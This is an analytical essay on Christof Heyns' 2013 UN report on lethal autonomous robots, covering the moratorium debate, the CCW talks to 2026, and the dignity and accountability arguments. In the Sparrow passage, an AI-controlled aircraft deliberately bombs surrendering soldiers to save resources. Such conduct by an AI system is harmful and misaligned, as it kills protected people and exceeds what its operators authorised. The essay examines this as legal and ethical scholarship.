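# Christof Heyns' 2013 UN report and the human-dignity argument against killer robots

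## What the 2013 report said, what it asked for and what became of it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Newspapers and campaigners usually call it a "killer robot". Governments first debated such weapons together in 2013, prompted by a report from the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) asked all states to suspend the testing, production and use of autonomous weapons until they had agreed on a common framework. Some of his worries were about the limits of the machines of the time, which better engineering might overcome. Two others might remain no matter how much the machines improved. One is the accountability gap, in which a weapon kills wrongfully and no person can properly be held responsible. The other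 is the dignity argument, that letting a machine decide to kill a person wrongs that person, however accurate the machine is.

### Why an expert on unlawful killings wrote about robots

The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states, appoints independent experts called Special Rapporteurs to follow one subject each. Rapporteurs are not UN staff and cannot bind a government. They write to governments about particular cases, visit countries that consent, issue press statements and report to the Council once a year. Heyns, a South African professor at the University of Pretoria, held the mandate on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016. Much of his work was familiar for the role, such as visiting Turkey and speaking out on death penalty cases in Iran, Iraq and the Gambia in the months before the 2013 report.

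The right to life ties robots to this mandate, and states may not suspend that right even in an emergency. A killing that the law does not permit is an arbitrary deprivation of life, which violates the right in peace and war alike. In peacetime, human rights law allows the police to kill only as a last resort, broadly speaking to save life. In armed conflict, international humanitarian law also applies. It governs how the parties may fight, and it allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters within limits. Under the rule of distinction, they may aim attacks at combatants and military objects but not at civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

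Heyns' predecessor, Philip Alston, had already raised the subject in 2010, when he asked for an expert group on robotic technology and its compliance with both bodies of law. An argument followed over armed drones, which the United States was using to kill suspected terrorists far from any recognised battlefield. Heyns learned from that argument that states can change their minds, as they had first used aeroplanes and drones in war only for surveillance and had ruled out offensive use. He therefore gave little weight to statements by governments able to build autonomous weapons that they did not currently envisage using them. He also borrowed a point from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Before a technology exists, people know too little about its risks to regulate it well, and once it exists, the interests behind it may be too strong. This was his reason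 for writing about weapons that, by his own account, no army had yet fully deployed.

Two documents published in November 2012 shaped the debate. On 19 November the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a complete ban on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons. On 21 November the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force", and it barred the development and fielding of autonomous weapons unless officials followed set review procedures. Heyns praised the directive as a form of moratorium and hoped that other states would build on it. That was a generous reading, since a state can satisfy a review procedure and then develop and field the weapons.

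### What counts as a lethal autonomous robot

Heyns called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs. His definition, which the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch already used, covers robotic weapons that can "select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from a person. The key element is the robot's "choice" of target and of lethal force. He put the word in quotation marks because autonomy in this sense does not imply free will or moral agency. Autonomy also differs from automation. A household appliance runs automatically in a structured and predictable setting, whereas an autonomous system works in an open and changing one, so its behaviour may be unpredictable.

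Heyns sorted weapons by the human's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, as with a remotely piloted drone, a person makes the decision to fire. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can override it. With humans out of the loop, no one intervenes after activation, although people still program the goals and decide when to switch the system on. Heyns distrusted on-the-loop supervision because robots often make decisions in nanoseconds, using information that the supervisor may have no practical way to see. He counted a weapon as a LAR if its supervisor could not intervene in time, since the human was then effectively out of the loop.

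His examples of existing systems ran from defensive guns to experimental aircraft:

- Phalanx, on US Navy cruisers, automatically detects, tracks and fires on anti-ship missiles and aircraft.
- C-RAM, also American, can automatically destroy incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.
- Harpy, an Israeli "fire-and-forget" weapon, detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters.
- Taranis, a British prototype drone, could search for and identify enemies but needed authority from mission command to attack them.
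- The X-47B, a US Navy prototype, could navigate by itself and was built to take off from and land on aircraft carriers.
- Samsung Techwin's guard robots, in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, detect targets with infrared sensors. Humans operated them, but they had an "automatic mode".

The list is hard to reconcile with Heyns' statement that nobody had yet deployed robots with "full lethal autonomy". Harpy, as he described it, already seems to fit his definition, which covers weapons that attack radars as well as those that attack people. He never settled whether his moratorium would apply to missile defences that navies had relied on for years.

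### From the reasoning to the recommendations

Heyns began with why there is pressure to build the weapons. War has become faster than human reactions, and a machine that needs no radio link can keep fighting after the enemy cuts communications. He then argued that states may go to war more readily if they risk fewer soldiers. He asked whether the weapons could obey international humanitarian law, and answered that this depends on the situation. He also argued that so many people share responsibility for what the weapons do that nobody may be held responsible. He feared that governments would use them outside armed conflict, where the stricter rules of human rights law apply, against demonstrators and domestic enemies. He thought states without the technology would bear the risks of war and might respond with reprisals or terrorism. He waited until after these arguments to ask whether it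 is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obey the law and save lives on balance. He then added other dangers, such as hacking and malfunction, and ended by surveying how treaties and non-binding instruments already restrict weapons.

Heyns questioned whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, but he refused to conclude that they never could. On distinction, he doubted that a robot could tell whether a soldier was wounded or surrendering. He doubted even more that it could identify fighters in counter-insurgency, where often only their conduct reveals them. He also saw difficulties with proportionality, because the value of a target changes from moment to moment and lawyers explain the rule with notions like "common sense" and "good faith" that programmers may or may not be able to turn into code. A system set only to return fire on a traditional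 battlefield might comply, while one that has to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. Heyns repeated in his conclusions that compliance was foreseeable in certain circumstances, especially if the weapons were used alongside human soldiers.

The law of targeting therefore cannot by itself support a halt to all such weapons, because it condemns only some uses. Heyns partly filled this gap with a burden of proof. "The onus is on those who wish to deploy LARs", he wrote, to show that specific uses should be permitted in particular circumstances, and he wanted "considerable proof". Opponents do not have to show that the weapons will fail. But those who wish to deploy them could, in principle, meet that burden, so an objection that no evidence could answer has to rest on the accountability gap or the dignity argument.

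Heyns' central recommendation was that the Human Rights Council ask every state to adopt a national moratorium on LARs until states have agreed on an international framework for them. The moratorium was to cover "at least" making and testing the weapons, buying or transferring them, and deploying or using them. The list omits research and development, though the words "at least" leave states free to go further. Heyns knew that arms treaties sometimes restrict research and development, but elsewhere he named the free pursuit of science as a strong reason against regulating them.

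He also wanted a high-level panel of experts in fields from robotics and military operations to law and philosophy, which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights was to set up as a priority. The panel was to publish a report within a year. Its mandate would be to take stock of the technology, evaluate the legal, ethical and policy issues, assess existing law, propose a framework and suggest how to follow up. Of states he asked four things:

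- to place a national moratorium on LARs;
- to declare a commitment to both bodies of law in everything they do with robotic weapons;
- to be as open as possible about their internal weapons reviews, in which, under article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, they check whether a new weapon would be lawful;
- to take part in international debate and work with the panel.

Heyns asked UN agencies to press for transparency, regional organisations to support the moratoria, and developers to write codes of conduct. He asked NGOs and the Red Cross to raise awareness and to help states bring their procedures into line with the law.

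Each state would declare its own moratorium without waiting for a treaty, and the moratorium would lapse once states had agreed on a framework, which might well allow some autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs that had started in London a few days before the report appeared online, wanted a treaty to ban these weapons permanently, but it backed Heyns. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham (2013), recorded in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* that the campaign regarded the moratorium as a first step towards a comprehensive ban. The International Association of Democratic Lawyers told the Council that a moratorium was "not a sufficient solution".

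### The debate of 30 May 2013

Heyns presented the report in Geneva on 30 May, and two dozen states responded. None objected to discussing the subject, but few supported the moratorium itself. According to the transcripts that Wareham published, Sierra Leone endorsed it in full, arguing that before the weapons came into widespread use, governments should settle who is to blame for unlawful killings and how to keep the weapons out of the wrong hands. Cuba also supported it, and its delegate feared that states which run no physical risk could turn any place in the world into a permanent battlefield. Pakistan thought the proposal too weak. Its delegate argued that the experience with drones showed that states can hardly restrict such a technology once it is in operation. She asked them to consider a ban like the one on blinding lasers, which they had adopted before armies used those weapons.

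The United Kingdom considered existing law sufficient and had no plans to support a ban. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, a summary by the British campaign group Article 36, lists it as the only state that also rejected the moratorium. The transcript does not fully support this, since the British delegate spoke only of a ban, though a government that sees no need for new rules has little reason to pause until they arrive. The German delegate was more tactful, describing three recommendations as worth considering, on obeying the law, on transparency and on international debate, and passing over the moratorium. The American delegate thanked Heyns for recognising Directive 3000.09, then pointed out that the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot missile defences, in service for decades, already met his definition. China wanted further study. Russia, which would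 later do more than most states to delay new rules, warned in 2013 that such machines could significantly undermine the international legal order.

No country whose systems Heyns had listed endorsed the moratorium. Of these, the United States and the United Kingdom spoke on the subject, and Israel and South Korea did not. France came closest to making its own commitment. It said that it neither had nor intended to acquire weapons able to fire independently, but it attached no terms to this declaration of policy. Neither Sierra Leone nor Cuba announced a national moratorium, and no state appears to have declared one on Heyns' terms since.

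The European Union, Austria, the United Kingdom and the United States all considered the Human Rights Council the wrong place for the issue, or at least not the main one. France and Brazil named the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as an alternative. Under this 1980 UN arms treaty, states had already restricted incendiary weapons and banned blinding lasers. Moving the issue to the CCW had drawbacks for Heyns' side of the argument. The CCW belongs to humanitarian law and arms control, whereas he had started from the right to life. Its members also decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

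### The CCW, from 2014 to November 2026

The members of the CCW held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and set up a formal group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, was the natural place to begin negotiating one.

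Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that. Halfway through the week, a large majority of the treaty's 128 parties was within reach, according to the campaign's own count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The minority was small but well armed, and according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to accept limits on what they could do.

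Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) is the most detailed account of the closed meetings where the text was drafted, but it is partisan, because he writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The plan at the start of the week was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the building could explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected both to the verb and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (report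 carried by The New Indian Express).

States therefore have two more years to draft an instrument by consensus, and they have not decided what legal force it will have. The campaigners called the mandate watered down. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry's statement, reproduced in Andreas Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), welcomed a significant step forward. Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem will have to pursue it outside the CCW.

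Activists cited in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News said that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a wide scale. The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 and kept the requirement of appropriate human judgement, but the directive's terms remain in dispute. In July, Noah Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and proposed an update. By December, the department was setting deadlines for a new command devoted to autonomous warfare, according to Brandi Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

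Thöni expects that, over the next two years, the weapons that humanitarian law forbids will be separated from those that it allows and states can regulate. In 2013, Heyns wondered whether situations could be sorted in much the same way. But his objection of principle is to weapons that the law would allow because they hit only lawful targets and cause no excessive harm to civilians, but that still leave the decision to kill a person to a machine.

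## Why Heyns and Asaro say a machine should not decide to kill

Heyns set out his objection in principle in nine paragraphs of the 2013 report. He was willing to assume that autonomous weapons obey the law and save lives "on average and in the aggregate". But he argued that if it is "inherently wrong" to let them decide whom to kill, then "no other consideration can justify" using them, however competent they become. He posed whether it is wrong as a question, but left little doubt that he thought it was.

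Doubts about distinction and proportionality mainly concern the safety of civilians. The dignity objection covers anyone the weapon might kill, including enemy fighters, which makes it harder to defend. The law allows soldiers to shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep or walking away, and the bullet does the same damage whether a person or a machine fires it. Heyns therefore has to explain what the enemy soldier loses when a machine makes the decision.

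### The reasons in the 2013 report

Heyns started from what people already let machines do. Sports officials let machines make line calls, which take only mechanical observation, but courts do not let machines decide cases, and legal systems are reluctant even to try a defendant who is absent. Robots help surgeons and rescue workers in matters of life and death, but none of them decides to kill.

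Heyns argued that a human being somewhere has to make the decision to kill and "internalize (or assume responsibility for) the cost of each life lost". He hoped that a society that takes on this responsibility will try harder to avoid the next war. He noted that leaders who had personally made the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations, and that nearly 70 years had passed without another global war. This is weak evidence, because nuclear weapons may explain that peace as well as conscience does, and leaders can feel responsible for a war whether or not a person chose each target.

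Heyns also wrote that "machines lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. A machine has no sense that killing is wrong and no life of its own to lose. Handing it the decision also removes a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". Heyns conceded with that qualification that much killing in war already happens without such a moment.

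Heyns took from the philosopher Robert Sparrow the charge that using these weapons treats people like "vermin" to be "exterminated", and he himself compared the weapons to a "mechanized pesticide". He admitted that terms like "killer robots" are emotive but thought that nobody could ignore the strength of the intuition behind them. A strong intuition does not by itself show that the weapons are wrong, however.

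His last reason was mercy. Human soldiers are capable of depravity, but some of them also show "grace and compassion" that the law does not require. A machine built to meet the legal minimum will never do more, so it may kill people whom a soldier would have spared. Engineers could reduce the number of such deaths by setting the machine to hold fire more often than the law requires, and Heyns himself reported the suggestion that robots "can shoot second". But the machine's restraint would still not be a person's choice to show mercy, so the argument has to be that this choice matters even when the number of survivors is the same.

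### Asaro's argument from due process

Heyns relied on Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, for the claim that such killings are unlawful as well as repugnant. Paragraph 90 of the report gives Asaro's view that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force, so that every death without one is an arbitrary deprivation of life. Paragraph 94, on morality and mortality, cites him again for the point that states banned landmines partly for this reason. Asaro had co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with Sparrow and two others, and the committee had already proposed in its mission statement that machines "should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

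The full argument is in Asaro (2012), *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. It can be set out as follows:

1. Everyone has a right to life, and others may override it only after due consideration of whether this killing is legitimate.
2. Due consideration belongs to law and justice, which consist partly in human judgement. People have to interpret the rules, ask whether they fit the case and answer for the outcome.
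3. An automated process cannot supply human judgement at any level of performance.
4. A killing that an automated process initiates, without a human determination that it is legitimate, is therefore arbitrary.
5. Arbitrary killing violates the right to life, so nobody may delegate to a machine the authority to initiate lethal force.

Asaro supported the claim about judgement with the rules on civilians who join in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, civilians lose their protection if they commit an act that meets three tests. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step. It must also be meant to support one side to the detriment of the other, so defending oneself against unlawful violence does not count. To apply these tests, a soldier has to interpret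 tactics, causes and intentions at once. Asaro contrasted this with chess, where the rules need no interpretation and a computer eventually beat the champion.

Engineers might overcome these difficulties. Asaro recognized this and separated the empirical question of whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it should. He based his answer to the moral question on the legal idea of due process, which he understood as the right to question the rules and their application and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding". A program might return the same verdicts as a good judge and still deny the defendant that right. He concluded that there is "no measure of performance" at which people should accept a machine in place of a human.

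The analogy is weaker on the battlefield, because an enemy soldier gets no hearing, lawyer or appeal, whether a person or a machine is shooting. All that remains of due process there is the attacker's own deliberation. Asaro therefore argued that the rule of distinction requires attackers to consider the lives an attack may end, as well as to tell combatants from civilians. This gives those under attack a much weaker right than a defendant's, but still one that only a person can honour. Asaro also argued that officers can delegate the authority to use force only to another responsible human being, whom they must then oversee.

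Asaro also gave a test for which weapons are unacceptable. The US Air Force's "kill chain" divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro calls a weapon autonomous if it carries out either the "target" or the "engage" step independently of direct human control. Under his test, a machine may still search for people, follow them and report the damage afterwards. His definition is broader than Heyns', which requires both steps.

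Putting a person at one of those two steps is necessary but not enough. Asaro imagined a poorly trained operator who watches a list of targets stream down a screen and presses a button to approve each one. Without enough time to deliberate or enough information, this operator "may be no better than an automaton". A legitimate decision requires someone who has time, training and information, and who is accountable for the result. Asaro put much of the blame on the designers, because it is irresponsible to build a system that is likely to lead to bad decisions. He also argued that poor human performance should not lower the standard, so a machine is not good enough just because an army can reduce its operators to the machine's level.

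If a machine became better than people at recognising civilians, Asaro would have it advise the soldier, who would still make the decision. This is his best reply to those who expect the weapons to save lives, because it keeps most of the gain in accuracy. But it gives up some of the military advantage, since a machine that only advises is no use when a fight is too fast for people or out of radio contact.

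### Does the law require human judgement or only assume it?

Two American legal scholars, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had anticipated this kind of objection but found it difficult to address because it "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not". Asaro answered that the principle is implicit in humanitarian law and in the structure of legal process. He argued that the law requires a human being as its legal agent, apart from any moral need for one.

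This is the weakest step in the argument. The diplomats who drafted the laws of war addressed them to human beings because only human beings fought wars. That does not mean they forbade attacks in which a human decides earlier and in more general terms. Landmines, which Asaro counted among the precursors of autonomous weapons, kill without anyone considering the victim. If humanitarian law already required human judgement in every case, mines would always have breached it. Yet states needed a special treaty in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, and it binds only the states that joined.

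The two legal texts that Heyns cited do not clearly prohibit a machine from deciding to kill. He quoted the fourth Hague Convention as requiring combatants "to be commanded by a person", but that rule sets out which militias count as lawful fighters, and an officer who sends out a robot could claim to satisfy it. He also invoked the Martens Clause, which originated in a Russian diplomat's proposal of 1899. Under the clause, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". That wording suits his argument, but lawyers dispute whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only guides how other rules are read.

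Laura Boillot, a campaigner on Asaro's side, told delegates in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014) that human control is implicit in existing law, but acknowledged that "currently there is no explicit requirement for it". The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, also stopped short of Asaro's conclusion. Its 2019 guidance, cited in Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), recommends that states not develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack "human compassion and judgment" unless they establish that the use conforms with the right to life. No state could establish that if killing without human judgement were arbitrary by definition.

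Asaro has a better reply than the appeal to what the drafters assumed. He argued that when commanders weigh civilian lives against a military objective, their moral decision helps to set the values being weighed. On this view a machine cannot get the answer right, because there is no right answer until a responsible person has judged. This reply works well for proportionality but less well for an attack on soldiers in an empty desert, where there are no civilians to weigh. The objection of principle is supposed to protect those soldiers too. The law therefore gives the objection some support but is not enough to establish it. Asaro in effect acknowledged this when he asked states to write the duty into a new treaty.

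### From arbitrary killing to dignity

The word "dignity" appears nowhere in the English text of the 2013 report, although the report does make the points about vermin, the absence of mercy and the value of each life. Asaro used the word in his conclusion, alongside morality, justice and law. Heyns adopted it within a year. His April 2014 report, in a passage reproduced by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), refers to the implications of autonomous weapons for "the rights to life and human dignity". The idea was already in circulation. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a Red Cross statement to the first CCW meeting that May, mentioned that some experts thought respect for human dignity makes the manner of killing matter even for lawful targets. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, Heyns argued at the same meeting that a machine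 which attacks without human deliberation is inherently inhumane and undermines dignity as well as the rights to life and due process.

Heyns developed the point in later talks to the CCW, which appear in the chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In 2015 he spoke of "death by algorithm", in which the person in the weapon's sights becomes an object, a string of zeros and ones. He compared this with the rule that a state may not behead even a prisoner lawfully sentenced to death. In the chapter *Autonomous weapons systems: living a dignified life and dying a dignified death*, Heyns (2016) wrote that drones had made people physically absent from the battlefield and that autonomous weapons would make them "psychologically absent" as well.

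The talk of objects draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that one must never treat a person merely as a means, because a person has dignity while a thing has only a price. Ulgen's *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2016) builds on Kant explicitly. Heyns came closest to Kant in 2015, when he said that letting uncontrolled machines kill some people to save others uses those killed as a means to an end. Kant's formula does not quite fit, because an army that kills an enemy soldier in order to win uses his death in the same way whether it sends a robot or a human soldier.

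Heyns (2017), *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, is the fullest statement of his view and relies more on a different argument. Each person, he wrote, is entitled to others' concern as a separate and irreplaceable individual, so someone has to consider whether force is necessary in the particular case. The programmer of an autonomous weapon decides in advance, about hypothetical people. Heyns compared this with a mandatory death penalty, which human rights bodies condemn because the legislature has settled the sentence before any judge has looked at the accused. He also cited a German law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner to be shot down. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned the law in 2006, partly because it violated the dignity of the people on board, even though shooting down the plane might have saved many others.

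Neither case applies easily to war, because the passengers were innocent and the condemned prisoner is already in custody, with a judge at hand. Heyns acknowledged that commanders in war may attack whole categories of people because of their status, without asking whether any one of them poses a threat. If dignity always required individual consideration, much ordinary artillery fire would violate it too. He avoided that result by asking for deliberation somewhere in the process leading to an attack, not necessarily before every shot, but this weakens the idea that someone must consider each victim.

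Heyns also made a more distinctive argument about hope. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a crippled American bomber and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down. Most people under fire have no real chance of such mercy, he admitted, but they can hope for it. When a human kills, the law must permit it and the person must be willing to do it, but an autonomous weapon removes the second requirement. Heyns thought that living with the knowledge that one might be killed by such a weapon already affects people's dignity. He was also concerned for the side using the weapons, whose members lose the chance to act as moral agents when machines kill in their name without anyone making the choice.

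Many critics ask how something as vague as dignity can outweigh lives. Heyns answered that the right to life is a right to a "dignified life", so dignity and life cannot compete. He took the phrase from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The African Charter, unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, makes dignity an explicit right. Lin (2015) presented a similar reading to the CCW in *The right to life and the Martens Clause*. This answer helps less than it seems to, since a civilian who dies because a human aimed less accurately than a machine has lost a dignified life too. Dignity appeals to campaigners because, as *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* points out, the argument is less susceptible to "technological fixes".

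### The weapons Heyns would allow

By 2017 Heyns had divided the debate into two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether the weapons can hit the right people at least as reliably as soldiers do, and whether anyone will answer for mistakes. The second, "Should they do it?", is whether machines may hold the power of life and death even if they can. Someone who cares only about the first question will stop objecting once the technology and the law are good enough. Heyns would still object, and he had moved from calling for a moratorium to calling for a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons. He told the CCW in 2015 that if such weapons could save lives, "that is a benefit we have to do without". He pointed out that human rights law forbids torture even where torture might save lives.

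Heyns used "fully autonomous" to mean without meaningful human control, a standard that the campaign group Article 36 had proposed. Such control requires a person to understand and influence an attack enough to be its real author and answer for it. Heyns said more simply that the weapon must remain a tool. People do not need full control, or even more control than the machine. He could imagine it being enough for them to write the original program and keep the power to override it, as long as events move slowly enough for someone to use that power.

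In one of Heyns' examples, a military commander is inside a building with a number of civilians. Instead of bombing the building, an army sends in a machine that identifies and attacks only the commander. Heyns thought this could count as meaningful human control, because a person chose the target, the space is confined and the machine strikes soon after release. But he wanted states to ask how likely armies are to abuse such a weapon elsewhere, and to give it up if the risk is too high, as many states did with landmines.

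Asaro sets a stricter condition than Heyns. He wanted a treaty principle that nobody may take a life without an informed human decision "in each and every use of force", and he would ban any system that removes people from that decision, though he left exemptions for borderline cases such as missile defences open to debate. Heyns would let a weapon choose the moment and carry out the attack by itself, as long as people have decided enough beforehand. Human Rights Watch now wants to ban autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control and also all those that target people, even Heyns's machine in the building, arguing that a target profile reduces a person to data.

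Heyns was stricter about the use of autonomous weapons by police. Police have a duty to protect the public, and before using deadly force they often have to judge whether a particular person really means to carry out a threat. He thought it would be hard for machines to do this work better than people. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* records his view that there is "significantly less room" for autonomous weapons in policing. He was also concerned about machines that fire tear gas or Tasers. He warned that the CCW has no mandate over policing, so the Human Rights Council would have to address these weapons' use by police.

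Even so, one of his examples of an acceptable system comes from a hostage rescue. Several police snipers aim at the hostage-takers, and a linked computer fires all the rifles at once when every sniper has a clear shot. By then, the snipers have already decided whom to shoot.

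## Who answers for a wrongful killing by a machine

If the linked rifles in Heyns' hostage rescue killed a hostage, investigators could ask each sniper why he had signalled a clear shot. Heyns feared that after a wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon, they might find nobody who had made a comparable decision. He began this part of his 2013 report with deterrence, arguing that people who expect to answer for breaking the law of war have a reason to obey it, and that civilians are less safe without that expectation. A robot has no moral agency, so no court can hold it responsible in any recognisable way. That leaves the programmers, the companies that build or sell the hardware, the commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon and the political leaders, and with so many people involved, each may have a good excuse.

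Heyns said that every candidate for responsibility might turn out to be inappropriate or impractical, though he did not claim that they all were. If they were, he argued, armies would have impunity for everything the weapons did, and a weapon whose nature makes responsibility impossible should count as unlawful and "abhorrent".

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The argument comes from Robert Sparrow, whom Heyns cited. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should be tried when a machine does it.

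Sparrow started from the principle that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought that we owe our enemies at least that much respect, and that if prosecutors could never identify a culprit, the effect on how armies fight would be disastrous. He then ruled out the possible culprits one at a time, beginning with the programmers. They may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army took over the risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

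The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land off target, but Sparrow argued that punishing the officer becomes less fair the more the machine, unlike a shell, really chooses its own targets, because the officer could not control the choice. The machine itself cannot be punished, because punishment has to make the culprit suffer in a way that would move us to pity if the culprit turned out to be innocent, and no foreseeable machine could suffer like that.

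Sparrow compared the machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to deserve punishment. If an army declared the commanding officer responsible, it would risk punishing him for something he could not prevent. Using the weapons is therefore unfair either to their victims or to the officer.

Sparrow's argument depends on a stronger kind of autonomy than Heyns' definition requires. A drone can meet that definition without having any motives, whereas Sparrow had in mind machines with something like their own beliefs and values, which they revise as they learn. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 were still like long-range artillery, for which the officer is responsible. He also accepted that sometimes nobody is to blame for an accident in war, and objected only to weapons for which this is typical.

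Asaro noted that criminal guilt normally requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind, which a weapon does not have. He added that the weapons may undermine commanders' duty to supervise subordinates, and so shield them from charges they would have faced if soldiers had done the same thing. He concluded that it was increasingly important to hold states accountable for how they design and use the weapons.

### One dead soldier and five possible defendants

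Suppose an army sends a drone over an enemy trench for an hour with instructions to attack anyone carrying a rifle. A soldier throws down his rifle, climbs out and raises his hands. The software still classifies him as armed, and the drone kills him.

A wrongful killing by a machine might lead to three kinds of responsibility. Criminal responsibility falls on individuals and usually requires intent or knowledge. In a civil case, a court may award the family damages for carelessness or a defective product. Under state responsibility, the killing counts as the act of a country, which then owes reparation.

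**The operator** who launched the drone is guilty of a war crime if he knew it would kill people who were surrendering, or if he saw the surrender and deliberately let the attack continue. If he expected the drone to hold fire, he probably committed no crime, even if he was careless. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent. She expects the test to shift towards the risks the user could foresee.

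**The commander** is guilty if she ordered the attack with the same knowledge. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, she might also be liable for failing to act. The doctrine applies to a military superior who had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces it to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal held liable for not preventing his troops' atrocities. Heyns doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough for courts to convict them.

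Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, finds a more basic obstacle to applying command responsibility. Commanders train and discipline soldiers and rely on their common sense, whereas a drone is equipment. The doctrine also requires a subordinate to have committed a complete crime, including its mental element, and software cannot do that. If the operator also acted in good faith, there was no crime for the commander to prevent, so what she should have known makes no difference.

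A programmer would be guilty of a war crime if he wrote the software to ignore raised hands so that the army could kill surrendering soldiers. Forgetting to train it on pictures of surrender may be negligent, but it is not a war crime. Years may pass between the programming and the death, so a court would have to ask what he could foresee. Bo also warns that opaque software may make it impossible to establish the cause. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that soldiers surrender by visible signs, such as raising their hands or waving a white flag. If Heller is right, a programmer could hardly claim that the software's failure to recognize surrender was unforeseeable.

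The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so it cannot try the manufacturer as a company. Suing the manufacturer for damages is a more natural route. Heyns reported a proposal modelled on strict product liability, under which the victim's family would have to prove a defect but not carelessness. He pointed out that such laws were largely untested on robots, and that victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so.

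**The political leader**, such as a defence minister who approved the drone, has the most protection. Under the court's statute, a civilian superior must have "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, and a subordinate must have committed one. A minister who sent the drone to war after reading that it shot surrendering soldiers in tests risks conviction, but one who approved a drone that had passed its tests does not.

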